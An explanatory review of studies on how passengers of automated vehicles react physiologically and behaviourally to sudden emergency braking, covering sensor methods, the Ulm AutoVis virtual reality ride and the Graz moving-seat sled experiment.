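# How passengers of automated vehicles react to sudden emergency braking: physiological and behavioural evidence from virtual reality, simulators and real vehicles

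## What sudden braking does to a passenger and how the reaction is measured

An automated vehicle drives itself, with no action needed from the people inside. A passenger is anyone who rides in one without controlling it, including a person in the driver's seat. Automated vehicles sometimes brake hard without warning, for instance when a cyclist cuts across their path or a sensor detects an obstacle that is not there. Passengers lurch forward, and they may blink, tense up, look around for the cause, say something, and stay agitated for a while afterwards. Hard braking has injured passengers of robotaxis (driverless taxis), and a stop that injures nobody can still frighten people.

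A few experiments, most published between 2018 and 2026, have recorded these reactions with wearable sensors, cameras, eye trackers and microphones. The earlier experiments used virtual reality and driving simulators, and the later ones used real vehicles. Their tools come from psychophysiology, the study of how mental states show in the body. Much of the older evidence on reactions in cars comes from drivers rather than passengers.

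### Why a passenger differs from a driver

*Persona-PhysioSync AV* (Giron, Sela and colleagues, 2024) summarises the six levels of driving automation defined by the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). A Level 0 car has no automation, and Level 1 adds an aid such as adaptive cruise control. At Level 2 the system can control the car, but the driver stays responsible and must be ready to step in. At Level 3 the system does most of the driving and a driver takes over in emergencies. Everyone on board is a passenger only at Levels 4 and 5, where the system handles all driving tasks. A Level 4 system does this only in the conditions it was designed for, such as a mapped city district, while a Level 5 system has no such limits.

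A driver who brakes hard has usually seen the reason, and has a foot on the pedal and hands on the wheel as the car slows. A passenger has no pedal and may be reading, looking at a phone or sitting where the hazard is out of sight. In *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's invehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles*, Bhide, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) suggest that passengers may perceive more risk than drivers because they may not understand what the vehicle is about to do and cannot intervene.

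In *Volunteer Muscle Activity in Dynamic Events*, Olafsdottir (2014) found that during automatic braking, passengers used their arms less and their lower backs more than drivers did, and moved further forward. *Estimating the Effects of Awareness on Neck-Muscle Loading in Frontal Impacts* used a sled to reproduce a mild frontal impact, and found that volunteers' heads moved more and their neck muscles started later when they did not expect it. *Study of the Emergency Braking Test with an Autonomous Bus*, which tested 18 volunteers in a real self-driving bus, included phone use as a condition because it changes where the head is when braking begins. It is less clear how much muscle tension protects or harms the neck. In *Surface Electromyography Study Using a Low-Cost System*, Santos-Cuadros, Fuentes del Toro and colleagues (2021) describe a continuing controversy over whether the necks of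 relaxed and tensed passengers behave differently at all.

### How hard a hard stop is

Engineers express braking strength in g, the acceleration of a falling object, which is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 0.5 g a vehicle loses about 4.9 metres per second of speed in every second. For constant braking at deceleration *a* from speed *v*, two formulas give the time and the distance:

time = *v* / *a*

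distance = *v*² / (2*a*)

At a constant deceleration of 0.5 g, a vehicle travelling at 35 km/h (9.72 metres per second) stops in about 2.0 seconds and covers 9.6 metres. At 0.8 g it needs about 1.2 seconds and 6.0 metres. Real stops take slightly longer because brakes need a few tenths of a second to reach full force.

*Driver Injury from Vehicle Side Impacts* simulates automatic emergency braking at decelerations of 0.4 to 0.7 g. In *Passenger muscle responses in emergency braking events with reclined seating* (Ren, Kang and colleagues, 2024), a human driver braked at about 1 g from 80 km/h with volunteers in the passenger seat. Braking this hard moves people a long way even when they wear a belt. In *Responses of Vehicular Occupants During Emergency Braking and Aggressive Lane-Change Maneuvers* (2024), the heads of average-sized men moved forward 227 millimetres and their torsos 126 millimetres.

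### Startle, orienting and stress

The startle reflex is an involuntary blink and muscle contraction within a fraction of a second of a sudden stimulus. It depends more on how suddenly the stimulus starts than on how strong it is. *In the Blink of an Eye* (Åsli and Flaten, 2012) reports that researchers typically trigger the reflex with sounds that reach full volume in under 10 milliseconds, and that a sound of only 60 decibels, about as loud as conversation, can be enough if it starts almost instantly. Touch and light can also trigger it. The reflex involves muscles in the eyelids, neck, shoulders, upper back, arms and legs. Researchers usually measure it by the blink, which they detect with electromyography (EMG), the recording of a muscle's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The eyelid closes 10 to 12 milliseconds after the muscle around the eye becomes active.

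The startle reflex is fast but unreliable. In *Evidence for Increased High Alpha Intermuscular Coherence* (2026), the median delay was 59 milliseconds in the neck, 71 in the shoulder and 76 in the upper arm. The share of sounds that triggered a response in the neck muscles fell from 56 to 13 percent over four blocks of trials. In *Comparison of the reticulospinal drive to lumbar erector spinae muscles* (2025), a 116-decibel sound triggered a neck response in 47 percent of trials, and an 80-decibel sound did so in 2.5 percent. A passenger who shows no neck startle may therefore be normal, and a passenger's reaction to a tenth emergency stop is a poor guide to their reaction to the first.

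Braking alone may not trigger the reflex, because the force builds up gradually. Sudden movement of the body can trigger it if the movement is intense enough, according to *Evidence for Startle Effects due to Externally Induced Lower Limb Movements*, but tests with seat belts suggest that ordinary braking is a weak trigger. Östh, Ólafsdóttir and colleagues (2013) braked a car automatically with volunteers in the driver's seat. When a motor tightened the belt shortly before the braking, the volunteers' muscles became active between 71 and 176 milliseconds after the tug. With a normal belt, their muscles responded to the load of the braking. Olafsdottir also saw startle-like activity in some volunteers when the belt tightened. A tug from the belt, a horn or a bang is therefore more likely to cause true startle than the slowing of the car.

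Muscle recordings from a moving vehicle cannot easily separate startle from balance, since the neck also tenses to hold the head up. The experiment in *Are cervical multifidus muscles active during whiplash and startle?* isolated startle by playing a 124-decibel tone to people who were not being moved. The tone was louder than most collisions between vehicles, which the same paper reports at 92 to 110 decibels.

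The orienting response is slower than the startle reflex. It turns attention to something new, typically with a brief slowing of the heart and a rise in skin conductance. *Wired to Connect* traces the idea to the Russian physiologist Ivan Sechenov in 1863 and the name to Ivan Pavlov, who also called it the "What is it?" reflex. *Myoclonus and other jerky movement disorders* places it after the startle reflex, in which muscles contract 20 to 150 milliseconds after the stimulus and then become inactive. From about 250 to 300 milliseconds, the person adjusts posture and turns towards the source. This orienting phase lasts 3 to 10 seconds or more and activates muscles in no fixed order. Either reaction can occur without the other.

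Other researchers distinguish startle from orienting by the kind of stimulus. *Differences in the Course of Physiological Functions and in Subjective Evaluations* describes a scheme in which brief, intense events produce startle, while weaker, more sustained ones produce orienting. An emergency stop can involve both kinds of event, starting with a jolt and then leaving the passenger puzzled until they find the cause.

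The stress response is a longer-lasting rise in bodily arousal after a perceived threat. Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro (2021), in *Sensitivity of Physiological Measures of Acute Driver Stress*, compare it to an alarm that prepares the body for action. The sympathetic nerves, which speed the body up, become more active, and the parasympathetic nerves, which slow it down, become less active. The heart beats faster and more evenly. The defence reflex is a related but quicker reaction in which the heart speeds up to supply energy for attack or escape. *Physiological reactivity at rest and in response to social or emotional stimuli* contrasts it with the slowing of the heart that accompanies orienting.

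These reactions overlap. A passenger may blink, look up and then become frightened within a couple of seconds, and can still be searching for the cause while stress builds. Orienting and stress both raise skin conductance, so their effects add up. They change heart rate in opposite directions, so a ten-second average may hide both effects. Heart rate can even fall after hard braking in a real vehicle.

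Most of the slower signals also peak after the vehicle has stopped. Zhang, Jipp and Ihme (2022), in *The Novelty Appraisal of the Feeling of Risk in Vehicles*, analysed 18 people who drove in a simulator while an oncoming car swerved towards them three times. On average, the pupil was widest after 3.2 seconds, the skin response peaked after 4.1, facial activity after 4.3 and heart rate after 5.0. Individual peaks varied by about two seconds or more either way, and these people were driving, so the figures are only a rough guide for passengers. In the 0.8 g stop from 35 km/h, the neck muscles can react while the vehicle is still doing 33 km/h, and the passenger starts to look around at about 27 km/h. Based on the average timings, the pupil would be widest about two seconds after the vehicle had stopped.

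### Skin conductance

Skin conductance, also called electrodermal activity or galvanic skin response, is how well the skin carries a small current, and it rises with sweating. Sympathetic nerves control the sweat glands of the palms and soles, which respond more to mental events than to heat. Posada-Quintero and Chon (2020), in *Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing*, liken the sweat ducts to variable resistors wired in parallel, so the total resistance drops as more ducts fill. Most devices put a small constant voltage across two electrodes and measure the current. If 0.5 volts drives 2.5 microamperes through the skin, the conductance is 2.5 / 0.5 = 5 microsiemens.

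The recording consists of a slowly changing part, called the skin conductance level, and faster responses added to it, each of which rises steeply and declines more slowly. A response starts 1 to 5 seconds after the event that triggers it and peaks 0.5 to 5 seconds after it starts. Researchers commonly ignore rises below 0.04 or 0.05 microsiemens, because movement and electrical noise can produce them.

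One skin response from one passenger after one stop is weak evidence of a reaction to the braking, because the skin also produces responses for no visible reason. *Peak Detection Approaches*, a guide to analysing these signals, gives a rate of one to three spontaneous responses a minute and recommends counting only responses that begin 1 to 3 or 1 to 4 seconds after the event. At three a minute, a window from 1 to 4 seconds would still contain a spontaneous response about one time in seven. The rate can be much higher in daily life, where people in *An ideographic study into physiology, alcohol craving and lapses* had from 0 to 24 responses a minute.

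People also differ a great deal in how much they sweat. Braithwaite and Watson (2015), in *Issues Surrounding the Normalization and Standardisation of Skin Conductance Responses (SCRs)*, reject the comparison of raw responses between individuals. A common remedy is the z-score, which expresses a value as its distance from the person's own average, in standard deviations:

*z* = (value − person's mean) / person's standard deviation

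Suppose one passenger's skin conductance averages 4 microsiemens, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and rises to 5 when the vehicle brakes. The z-score is (5 − 4) / 0.5 = 2. Another passenger averages 12, with a standard deviation of 1, and rises to 13. The increase is the same, but the z-score is only 1. The z-score also depends heavily on which part of the recording is used to calculate the mean and standard deviation. If the first passenger sat very still before the braking and the standard deviation over that period was 0.1, the same rise would give a z-score of 10.

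Researchers must also choose a baseline, the stretch of recording before an event that they compare with the reaction. Zhang and colleagues used the last second before the car swerved. That suits a slow signal such as skin conductance better than it suits heart rate, because one second contains only one or two heartbeats.

### Heart rate and heart rate variability

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical signal through electrodes on the chest, and each heartbeat appears as a sharp spike. The time between spikes gives the heart rate, so an interval of 800 milliseconds corresponds to 60,000 / 800 = 75 beats a minute. A wristband instead shines light into the skin and measures how much returns, which changes as each pulse of blood passes. The resulting pulse wave is rounder than the ECG spike, so its timing is harder to measure precisely, and wrist movement distorts it.

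Heart rate variability is the amount by which the time between beats varies. A common measure is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. Take four intervals of 800, 850, 820 and 870 milliseconds. The differences between neighbours are 50, −30 and 50, and so:

RMSSD = √[(50² + 30² + 50²) / 3] = √1,967 ≈ 44 milliseconds

Small timing errors have a large effect on RMSSD. If a sensor places the beat between the second and third intervals 20 milliseconds too late, the intervals become 800, 870, 800 and 870. Their mean is still 835 milliseconds, but RMSSD rises from 44 to 70. The light sensor in the widely used Empatica E4 wristband takes 64 readings a second, so its readings are almost 16 milliseconds apart.

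Costantini, Chiappini and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in *Wrist-Worn Sensor Validation for Heart Rate Variability and Electrodermal Activity Detection*. Fourteen people wore the E4 and chest electrodes while they rested, watched film clips, saw a frightening face accompanied by a scream, and used mock driving controls while watching traffic videos. The average interval between beats agreed well with the ECG throughout. RMSSD agreed moderately when people sat still, but not at all during the scream or the two riskier driving videos. The scream is the condition most like an emergency stop, so wrist measurements of RMSSD would probably be unreliable during sudden braking.

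Even a perfect sensor would record only about a dozen heartbeats in the ten seconds after an event, which is few for calculating RMSSD. Zhang and colleagues used windows of that length and found no change in RMSSD across their three events. Kerautret and colleagues combined 26 publications on driver stress and found a moderate rise in heart rate (0.42 standard deviations) and a similar widening of the pupil, but no reliable change in RMSSD. The estimate for skin conductance was larger, at 0.96, but results varied so much between studies that it fell just short of statistical significance. This is a reason to be cautious about skin conductance, but it does not prove that the measure fails. Only three of the heart rate comparisons, with 44 people in all, came from fully automated driving, and together they showed almost no effect.

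### Eyes, posture and hands

An eye tracker films the eyes, usually under infrared light, and measures where they point and how wide the pupils are. Pupils widen with arousal and mental effort, but they respond to light first. In *Orienting and Emotional Perception*, people's pupils narrowed briefly when a picture appeared and only then widened. Bhide and colleagues cite evidence that ambient light strongly affects pupil size. In braking experiments, brake lights that come on or a dark truck that fills the view can therefore change the pupil even if the passenger feels no emotion. Data loss is also a problem, and Zhang and colleagues had to discard the pupil recordings of four of their 18 participants.

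A blink appears in such a recording as a short gap. People blink every few seconds anyway, so to recognise a startle blink, researchers need to know its timing to within a few hundredths of a second. A tracker that takes 120 images a second, or one every 8 milliseconds, is fast enough. The face camera that Zhang and colleagues used took 15 a second, or one every 67 milliseconds, which was barely enough to tell whether a blink fell within the startle period.

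A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot. The number, length and location of fixations show what a passenger looks at after the stop, and how soon. Danger tends to narrow the area people scan. Bhide and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Chapman and Underwood in which people who watched films of dangerous traffic events fixated for longer and scanned a smaller area than people who watched safe ones.

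Cameras with body markers, pressure mats in the seat and the hand tracking in some virtual reality headsets record whether passengers lean back, grab something or raise their hands. In a real vehicle, braking itself causes part of this movement, because the body keeps moving forward while the seat slows down. In a static simulator the seat does not move, so passengers produce all of the movement themselves. The same forward lean can therefore have different causes in the two settings.

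### What a wristband can catch

The E4 measures skin conductance four times a second, or once every 250 milliseconds. The muscle contractions of the startle reflex begin within 150 milliseconds and can start and finish between two readings. A faster sensor would not help, because the sweat glands take at least a second to respond and the reflex is over by then. Four readings a second are enough in principle to measure arousal, since a response that takes 0.5 to 5 seconds to rise gives 2 to 20 readings as it rises. *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses* (2026) recorded skin conductance 1,000 times a second and then kept only 10 readings a second for the analysis.

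The sensor's position is a bigger concern than its speed. The wrist has fewer sweat glands than the palm, according to *Assessing Day-to-Day Emotion Dynamics Within the Whole Family* (2025), and Costantini and colleagues found no consistent agreement between skin conductance at the wrist and at the fingers. Their finger electrodes were also an imperfect reference, showing no fast responses in 29 to 43 percent of cases during the driving videos. *An ideographic study into physiology, alcohol craving and lapses* refers to an earlier test in which the E4 gave valid response sizes only under strong, sustained stress, a condition that a two-second stop hardly meets. Newer models may have the same problem, because the E4 shares its sensor hardware with its successor, the EmbracePlus, according to *Driving-Context Classification from Wearable Physiological and Motion Signals During Real-World Driving*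 (2026).

Psychologists distinguish arousal, the intensity of an emotion, from valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Åsli and Flaten explain that skin conductance tracks only arousal. In *Orienting and Emotional Perception*, both skin conductance and pupil size rose more for pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones. Even with perfect measurement, a terrified passenger, a merely surprised one and one who enjoys the jolt could therefore all produce the same curve.

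Zhang and colleagues faced this difficulty when they found that pupil and skin reactions shrank as the swerving car became familiar. This fits the idea that the reactions reflect novelty, but the drivers may simply have become less aroused, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations. Measuring the startle reflex could partly solve the problem, because the reflex grows stronger when a person is afraid and weaker when the person is in a pleasant state. However, this requires EMG electrodes and repeated sudden noises, which would disturb the ride. In practice, researchers have to ask passengers what they felt or look for signs of it in their faces and words.

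### The Wizard of Oz method

Braking hard with passengers in a truly driverless vehicle is expensive and difficult to do safely. Many researchers instead use a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a vehicle that participants believe drives itself. A partition or a disguised seat may hide the driver, or an apparent safety supervisor may secretly work a second set of controls. The researchers usually reveal the deception afterwards.

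The method exposes passengers to real forces on a real road while a human watches for danger. Bhide and colleagues describe an experiment with a mimicked automated vehicle in which passengers had higher heart rates and lower heart rate variability during the ride than at rest. A person cannot press a brake pedal in exactly the same way thirty times, so some participants get a harder stop than others. Passengers must also believe that the vehicle is driving itself, because those who suspect a human is at the controls may be reacting to a driver's mistake rather than a machine's.

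## The Ulm virtual reality ride: a car brakes for a cyclist

Virtual reality lets researchers stage an emergency stop without a road, a hidden driver or any risk of a crash. In *AutoVis*, Jansen, Segschneider and colleagues (2023) used it at Ulm University in Germany, where safety rules forbade a study in a real automated vehicle. They recorded three people riding through a virtual San Francisco in a car that braked suddenly when a cyclist crossed the street.

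The braking was a small part of the work on AutoVis, a program for analysing studies of how people use the controls and displays in vehicles. Its developers made their own recording to demonstrate the program because they found no suitable public dataset. Their paper therefore describes in detail how to record a passenger in many ways at once, but gives only a few observations of what the passengers did. It contains no physiological statistics and no comparison with a ride without braking.

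### Equipment

Participants sat in the left of two stationary chairs, placed side by side like the front seats of a car. Through the headset they saw the inside of a Tesla Model X that drove itself at about 35 km/h with SAE Level 4 automation. The route was about 2,400 metres long and copied downtown San Francisco, which the team chose because Waymo already ran driverless taxis there.

Each recording session lasted 12 minutes. At a steady 35 km/h the route would take about four minutes, so either the car stood still for much of the session or the recording included time before and after the drive.

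| Equipment | What it recorded |
|---|---|
| HTC Vive Pro Eye headset | Gaze direction and pupil size |
| Microphone in the headset | Speech |
| Empatica E4 wristband | Pulse wave, time between heartbeats, skin conductance, skin temperature, wrist acceleration |
| Microsoft Kinect depth camera | Body posture and movement |
| Leap Motion sensor on the headset | Hand movement |
| Webcam | Video of the participant |
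| Simulation software | Touches of virtual surfaces |
| Supervisor with a button | Gestures such as pointing |

The supervisor watched each participant and pressed the button to label any gesture they saw, because a person can recognise gestures that software would miss. Jansen and colleagues warn that the timing of these labels could be slightly off. The labels are precise enough to show that someone gestured after the car braked, but not whether the movement began within the fraction of a second typical of startle.

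### The four tasks

The ride began with a navigation task on Lombard Street, where participants asked the car for their location. Next, a second passenger got in. Participants saw a virtual figure enter the car in the headset, and a real person sat down on the empty chair in the laboratory. The car then braked for the cyclist. Finally, participants asked about a landmark, the Transamerica Pyramid. In every task they could use touch, gesture, gaze and speech, alone or in combination.

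Each participant experienced only one emergency stop, so nobody had become used to it. The second passenger gave them someone to talk to, which makes spoken reactions more likely. However, meeting and talking to a newcomer can raise arousal, and this happened shortly before the braking. If it raised participants' baseline arousal, a reaction to the cyclist would be harder to detect.

Jansen and colleagues do not report how hard the car braked, how long the cyclist was visible beforehand or how close the car came to a collision, so another team could copy the general set-up but not reproduce the same stop.

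### What the passengers did

The paper presents its findings as a story about two invented characters: Anna, a researcher who uses AutoVis to explore the recording, and Jacob, a colleague who knows more about physiology. The three participants and their data were real, but the conclusions in the story illustrate how someone might use the program.

Anna first checks the physiological curves around the moment of braking and finds nothing unusual compared with the average. She concludes that there was no measurable reaction and that the participants probably felt safe and trusted the car. Still worried that she has missed something, she asks Jacob to check. He compares heart rate with skin conductance, suspects that the two are related and labels the relevant moments for her. Jansen and colleagues do not describe what he saw, so it is unclear whether the braking produced a physiological reaction.

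The behaviour was easier to see. When Anna replays the scene from the passenger seat, some participants raise their hands in surprise while looking at the cyclist, and talk briefly about the cyclist with the other passenger. With three participants, "some" probably means two. The paper gives no times for these reactions. It does for the landmark task, in which all three participants looked at the building, then pointed at it, then asked about it, with an average of half a second between actions.

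Raised hands are a plausible sign of surprise, but they have other explanations. Participants knew they could control the car with gestures, so one of them may have been trying to signal to it. A person may also raise their hands to brace for an impact or to point out the cyclist. The conversation makes it fairly certain they noticed the cyclist but does not show how alarmed they were.

### Replaying a ride

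AutoVis first converts the recordings into a common format. Image-recognition programs can add missing information, such as the positions of nearby cars or a person's posture in a video. AutoVis then stores the results in a single file with the events, the positions of objects at each moment and the physiological data. Timestamps link this file to the video and sound so that they play back in sync.

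Each device takes readings at its own rate. Timestamps put these readings on one time scale, provided the devices' clocks agree. If the wristband's clock is two seconds ahead, a skin response that begins three seconds after the car brakes will appear to begin after five. An analyst who counts only responses that begin one to four seconds after the braking would wrongly exclude it.

A sudden stop is a single event, so measuring responses to it requires timing more precise than the nearest second. Peeters, Dirks and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement*, marked the start and end of their tasks to the nearest second. They considered this adequate because they compared whole tasks lasting minutes, not responses to single events.

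On a desktop screen, AutoVis shows the curves, videos and a timeline beside a three-dimensional model of the street. With a headset, an analyst can enter the model and sit in the car. Each participant appears as a moving avatar that reproduces their recorded posture, and coloured lines trace the paths of their heads and hands. Heatmaps colour the surfaces that participants looked at, touched or pointed to, inside the car and on the street.

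Replay is particularly useful for connecting a reaction with its cause. The avatar and the gaze heatmap together show that the person raised a hand while looking at the cyclist. A webcam video of someone in a headset shows the raised hand but not what the person is looking at.

Both displays can also mislead. A heatmap adds up gaze over time, so it does not show whether participants saw the cyclist before or after the car began to brake. Those who saw the cyclist first may have expected the stop, while the others had to work out why the car was braking. The analyst has to use the timeline to tell the two groups apart, and the paper does not report which participants saw the cyclist before the braking began.

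AutoVis can also merge all participants into one avatar by averaging the position of each joint. If one person raises a hand by 45 centimetres and two others keep still, the merged avatar's hand rises by 15 centimetres. This makes one person's large movement look like a slight movement by everyone.

AutoVis uses separate programs to detect emotions and stress from faces. Their labels would be unreliable for the Ulm participants because a VR headset covers the eyes and forehead. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that the programs make mistakes and that analysts must review all the output.

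### The 1.5 × interquartile range rule

To help analysts find unusual moments, AutoVis draws a red line at the average of each curve and marks outliers in yellow. It identifies outliers by a standard rule based on quartiles. The first quartile (Q1) is the value below which the lowest quarter of the readings fall, and the third quartile (Q3) is the value above which the highest quarter fall. The distance between them is the interquartile range (IQR). A reading is an outlier if it lies outside these limits:

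lower limit = Q1 − 1.5 × IQR

upper limit = Q3 + 1.5 × IQR

For example, eight skin conductance readings, in microsiemens and sorted by size, might be 4.0, 4.1, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.3, 4.4 and 5.0. The median of the lower four is 4.1 and the median of the upper four is 4.35, so the IQR is 0.25. The limits are 4.1 − 0.375 = 3.725 and 4.35 + 0.375 = 4.725, so the rule marks only the 5.0 reading.

The rule is simple and a few extreme values hardly change its limits, but it ignores the order of the readings. This is a problem for skin conductance, which often drifts. If a passenger's level rises steadily from 3.5 to 5.5 microsiemens over the session, the quartiles are about 4.0 and 5.0, and the upper limit is 6.5. The rule would then miss a jump from 4.8 to 5.6 when the car brakes, even though a rise of 0.8 microsiemens is far above the usual minimum for a skin response.

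Comparison with the average line has a similar weakness. The average in the same session is about 4.5, so an early jump from 3.9 to 4.5 would only reach the line and could look normal. Comparing the reaction with the few seconds before the braking would reveal both jumps.

The rule also marks readings when nothing has happened. If readings follow a bell curve, about 0.7 percent fall outside the limits. At four readings a second, a 12-minute session contains 2,880 readings, of which about 20 would be outliers by chance. Jansen and colleagues advise caution for this reason. The marks help researchers decide where to look, but they cannot prove whether a passenger reacted.

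### Does a flat curve mean trust?

Anna's conclusion that the participants trusted the car fits poorly with their behaviour. If some were surprised enough to raise their hands, their skin conductance should also have risen, because surprise normally causes an orienting response. No rise was visible, which suggests that the surprise was mild or that the measurements missed the response.

There is good reason to doubt the wristband's measurements. When Costantini and colleagues tested the same model, it detected on average only 52 percent of the heartbeats in the ECG before further processing. They recovered nearly all of the missing beats with software and manual corrections, but Jansen and colleagues describe no such step. Costantini and colleagues also suspected that people's abrupt movements during the scream in their test had disturbed the pulse signal. A passenger who throws up their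 hands when the car brakes may therefore disturb the heart rate recording at that moment.

A wristband can miss part of the skin conductance response to mild stress. Peeters and colleagues compared the EmbracePlus, the successor to the E4 (discontinued in 2025), with a research sensor that had gel electrodes on the same wrist. They obtained usable recordings from 41 people. When participants walked along a virtual plank 80 storeys up, both devices recorded increases in all four measures of skin conductance. When they named colours under time pressure, a milder task, the research sensor again recorded increases in all four, but the EmbracePlus missed the increases in the number and total size of skin responses, the measures most relevant to a brief event.

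This is indirect evidence about the Ulm ride, because the EmbracePlus tends to give lower readings than the E4. The E4 can detect some changes in arousal. In *Selecting optimal wearables for measuring physiological arousal in robot-delivered mindfulness-based exercises*, its readings rose after a stressful exercise and fell after a relaxing one, although they did not match those of a second device. A flat E4 curve is therefore better evidence against strong, lasting fear than against a brief fright.

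The stationary chair may also have weakened the reaction, because participants saw the street stop moving but felt no force pushing them forward and no belt holding them back. *Fly Away* (Meinhardt, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), from the same Ulm group, tested the effect of motion on 40 people in a virtual air taxi. The half who sat in a moving chair reported less trust, understanding and acceptance than the half who felt no motion. The study measured opinions about a flight rather than reactions to a braking car, but it suggests that a stationary simulator can make people appear more trusting than they would be in a moving vehicle.

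People in a simulator also know that nothing can hit them. In *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, a hazard raised drivers' heart rates by 4 beats a minute in a real car but had no effect in a simulator. The plank walk shows that virtual reality can still be frightening, but a car that stops correctly for a cyclist is a much weaker threat. The plank task also lasted three minutes, and people walked on a real plank laid on the floor, so part of the increase in skin conductance may have come from moving.

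*Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal* reports that an unexpected stop in a real driverless pod raised passengers' skin conductance, but it found no significant difference in heart rate. Eye measurements may reveal reactions that wrist sensors miss. In *Passenger physiology in self-driving vehicles during unexpected events*, passengers on a closed test track blinked less when dummies shaped like deer or people appeared in the vehicle's path, and their eye and head movements changed. The Ulm headset recorded gaze and pupil size, but Jansen and colleagues do not report how either changed during the braking.

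Three participants would be too few even with perfect sensors. If none of them reacted, the true share of passengers who react could still be as high as 63 percent, because at that rate all three would fail to react about one time in twenty.

A flat curve is weaker evidence that a passenger is calm if the sensor often records flat curves for frightened passengers too. Suppose 50 passengers are calm and 50 are frightened, and 45 of the calm ones have flat curves. If a good sensor records flat curves for only 5 of the frightened passengers, then 45 of the 50 flat curves, or 90 percent, belong to calm people. If a poor sensor records flat curves for 30 of them, the share is 45 out of 75, so a flat curve raises the chance that a passenger is calm only from 50 to 60 percent.

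Calm is also different from trust. A passenger may stay calm because they trust the car, because they know that the cyclist is not real or because they were looking elsewhere. Someone who trusts the car completely may still jump when it brakes. In another story in the AutoVis paper, two invented analysts similarly infer low trust from behaviour. They watch recordings of people reading a newspaper in a car and suggest that those who often looked up may have had little trust in it. To test either idea, researchers would have to ask passengers about their trust, ideally before and after the event. Jansen and colleagues report no such ratings from the Ulm ride.

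### Later work with AutoVis

The developers of AutoVis interviewed five doctoral researchers at their own institute before designing it. They evaluated it mainly by working through examples themselves, and planned a study in which outside experts would use it. Such a study could show whether AutoVis helps analysts avoid mistakes like Anna's, or whether vivid replays make them too confident.

The only follow-up, *A Demonstration of AutoVis* (Jansen, Britten and colleagues, 2023), came a few months later and added a way to select objects by looking at them and pinching two fingers together. It also shows how AutoVis can reconstruct a crash, using the example of two human-driven cars in New York. The team created the crash data as an example, with the same recording equipment as before, so the reconstruction adds no evidence about passengers of automated vehicles.

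Pascal Jansen's staff page at Ulm University, which includes publications up to April 2026, lists neither the planned expert study nor a larger version of the cyclist ride. No other group appears to have published an AutoVis analysis of sudden braking, although the program and sample datasets are freely available.

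## The Graz moving-seat experiment: how far the head and body move

The chairs in Ulm did not move, so participants saw the car stop but did not feel it. Rajinovic, Safikhani and colleagues at Graz University of Technology in Austria mounted a seat on a motorised sled for their study, *Testing of human reactions during braking manoeuvres combining a physical test bed* (2022). They belted in 27 volunteers, showed them the inside of an automated car through a VR headset and moved the seat abruptly while most of them were busy with something else.

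Rajinovic and colleagues work on crash protection rather than emotion. Cars increasingly brake by themselves just before a collision, which moves people out of the position in which seat belts and airbags work best, so engineers want to know how far the head travels. They cannot find this out from ordinary crash-test dummies, which have no muscles, and volunteers in a laboratory may stiffen up while they wait for the jolt. The team hoped that VR would make people forget the laboratory and move as they would in a car.

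### What the sled reproduced

The sled pulled the seat backwards from rest. To the person in the seat this feels like braking, because in both situations the body moves forward relative to the seat. The acceleration rose smoothly to 0.5 g and fell again within one second, and the sled took another second to come to a halt. If the first second followed half a sine wave, the change in speed was:

speed change = 2 × peak acceleration × duration / π = 2 × 4.9 × 1 / 3.14 ≈ 3.1 metres per second

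The sled's speed changed by about 11 km/h. A car stopping from 35 km/h loses about three times as much speed, which takes two seconds at a constant 0.5 g. The sled therefore imitated a brief, firm press of the brakes rather than a complete emergency stop.

One second may still be long enough to capture most of the head's forward movement. When Hwang and Kim braked a minivan at 0.96 g in *Responses of Vehicular Occupants During Emergency Braking and Aggressive Lane-Change Maneuvers*, passengers in upright seats had moved almost as far forward as they would go after about half a second.

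### Ten trials

The volunteers were 13 men and 14 women aged 21 to 48, all students or staff of the university. Sixteen had some background in vehicle safety, so they knew more about such tests than most passengers. All 27 volunteers went through ten trials in the same order.

| Trial | What the volunteer saw and did | Delay before the sled moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory, seen through the headset's cameras, with a countdown | 5 s |
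| 2 | Laboratory again, no countdown | 10 s |
| 3 | Virtual car: dial a phone number | 10 s |
| 4 | Virtual car: check the weather | 7 s |
| 5 | Virtual car: read the news | 14 s |
| 6 | Virtual car: play a game | 17 s |
| 7 | Virtual car: read the news | 22 s |
| 8 | Virtual car: play a game | 6 s |
| 9 | Virtual car: dial a phone number | 15 s |
| 10 | Virtual car: check the weather | 3 s |

In the virtual car, icons floated in front of the volunteers, who touched them with a virtual forefinger. They could enter a number on a keypad, look up the weather in Graz or Vienna, read invented news stories or play noughts and crosses. Headphones played easy-listening music.

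Ten infrared cameras followed reflective markers on the headset and the seat, 100 times a second. Head excursion is how far the head moves forward relative to the seat, and the team calculated its peak as follows:

peak head excursion = furthest forward position − starting position

Excursion is the distance between the two positions, both measured relative to the seat. If the head starts 50 millimetres in front of a reference point on the seat and reaches 210, the excursion is 160 millimetres. If someone is already leaning 60 millimetres further forward and reaches the same point, it is only 100, so two people with different excursions can end up in the same position.

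### Distracted volunteers moved less

On average, volunteers' heads moved further in the countdown trial than in the first weather, news and game trials (p = 0.004, 0.022 and 0.003 respectively, corrected for 15 comparisons). Rajinovic and colleagues had expected the smallest excursions in the countdown trial, because volunteers could tense their muscles in advance. The first phone trial did not differ significantly from the countdown trial. Eight volunteers moved further in the countdown trial than in any of their other nine trials, whereas two or three would be expected to do so by chance.

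These figures come from 26 volunteers. The team excluded one man whose head moved much further than anyone else's and who had taken part in discussions about the study's design. His knowledge of the study is a reasonable ground for excluding him, but the team decided to do so after seeing his results.

The comparison does not show that VR reduced head movement. The countdown trial always came first, and it also differed from the others in what people saw, what they were doing and whether they knew when the sled would move. The second trial is a fairer comparison because people also saw the laboratory but had no countdown. None of the four VR tasks differed significantly from the second trial after the same correction.

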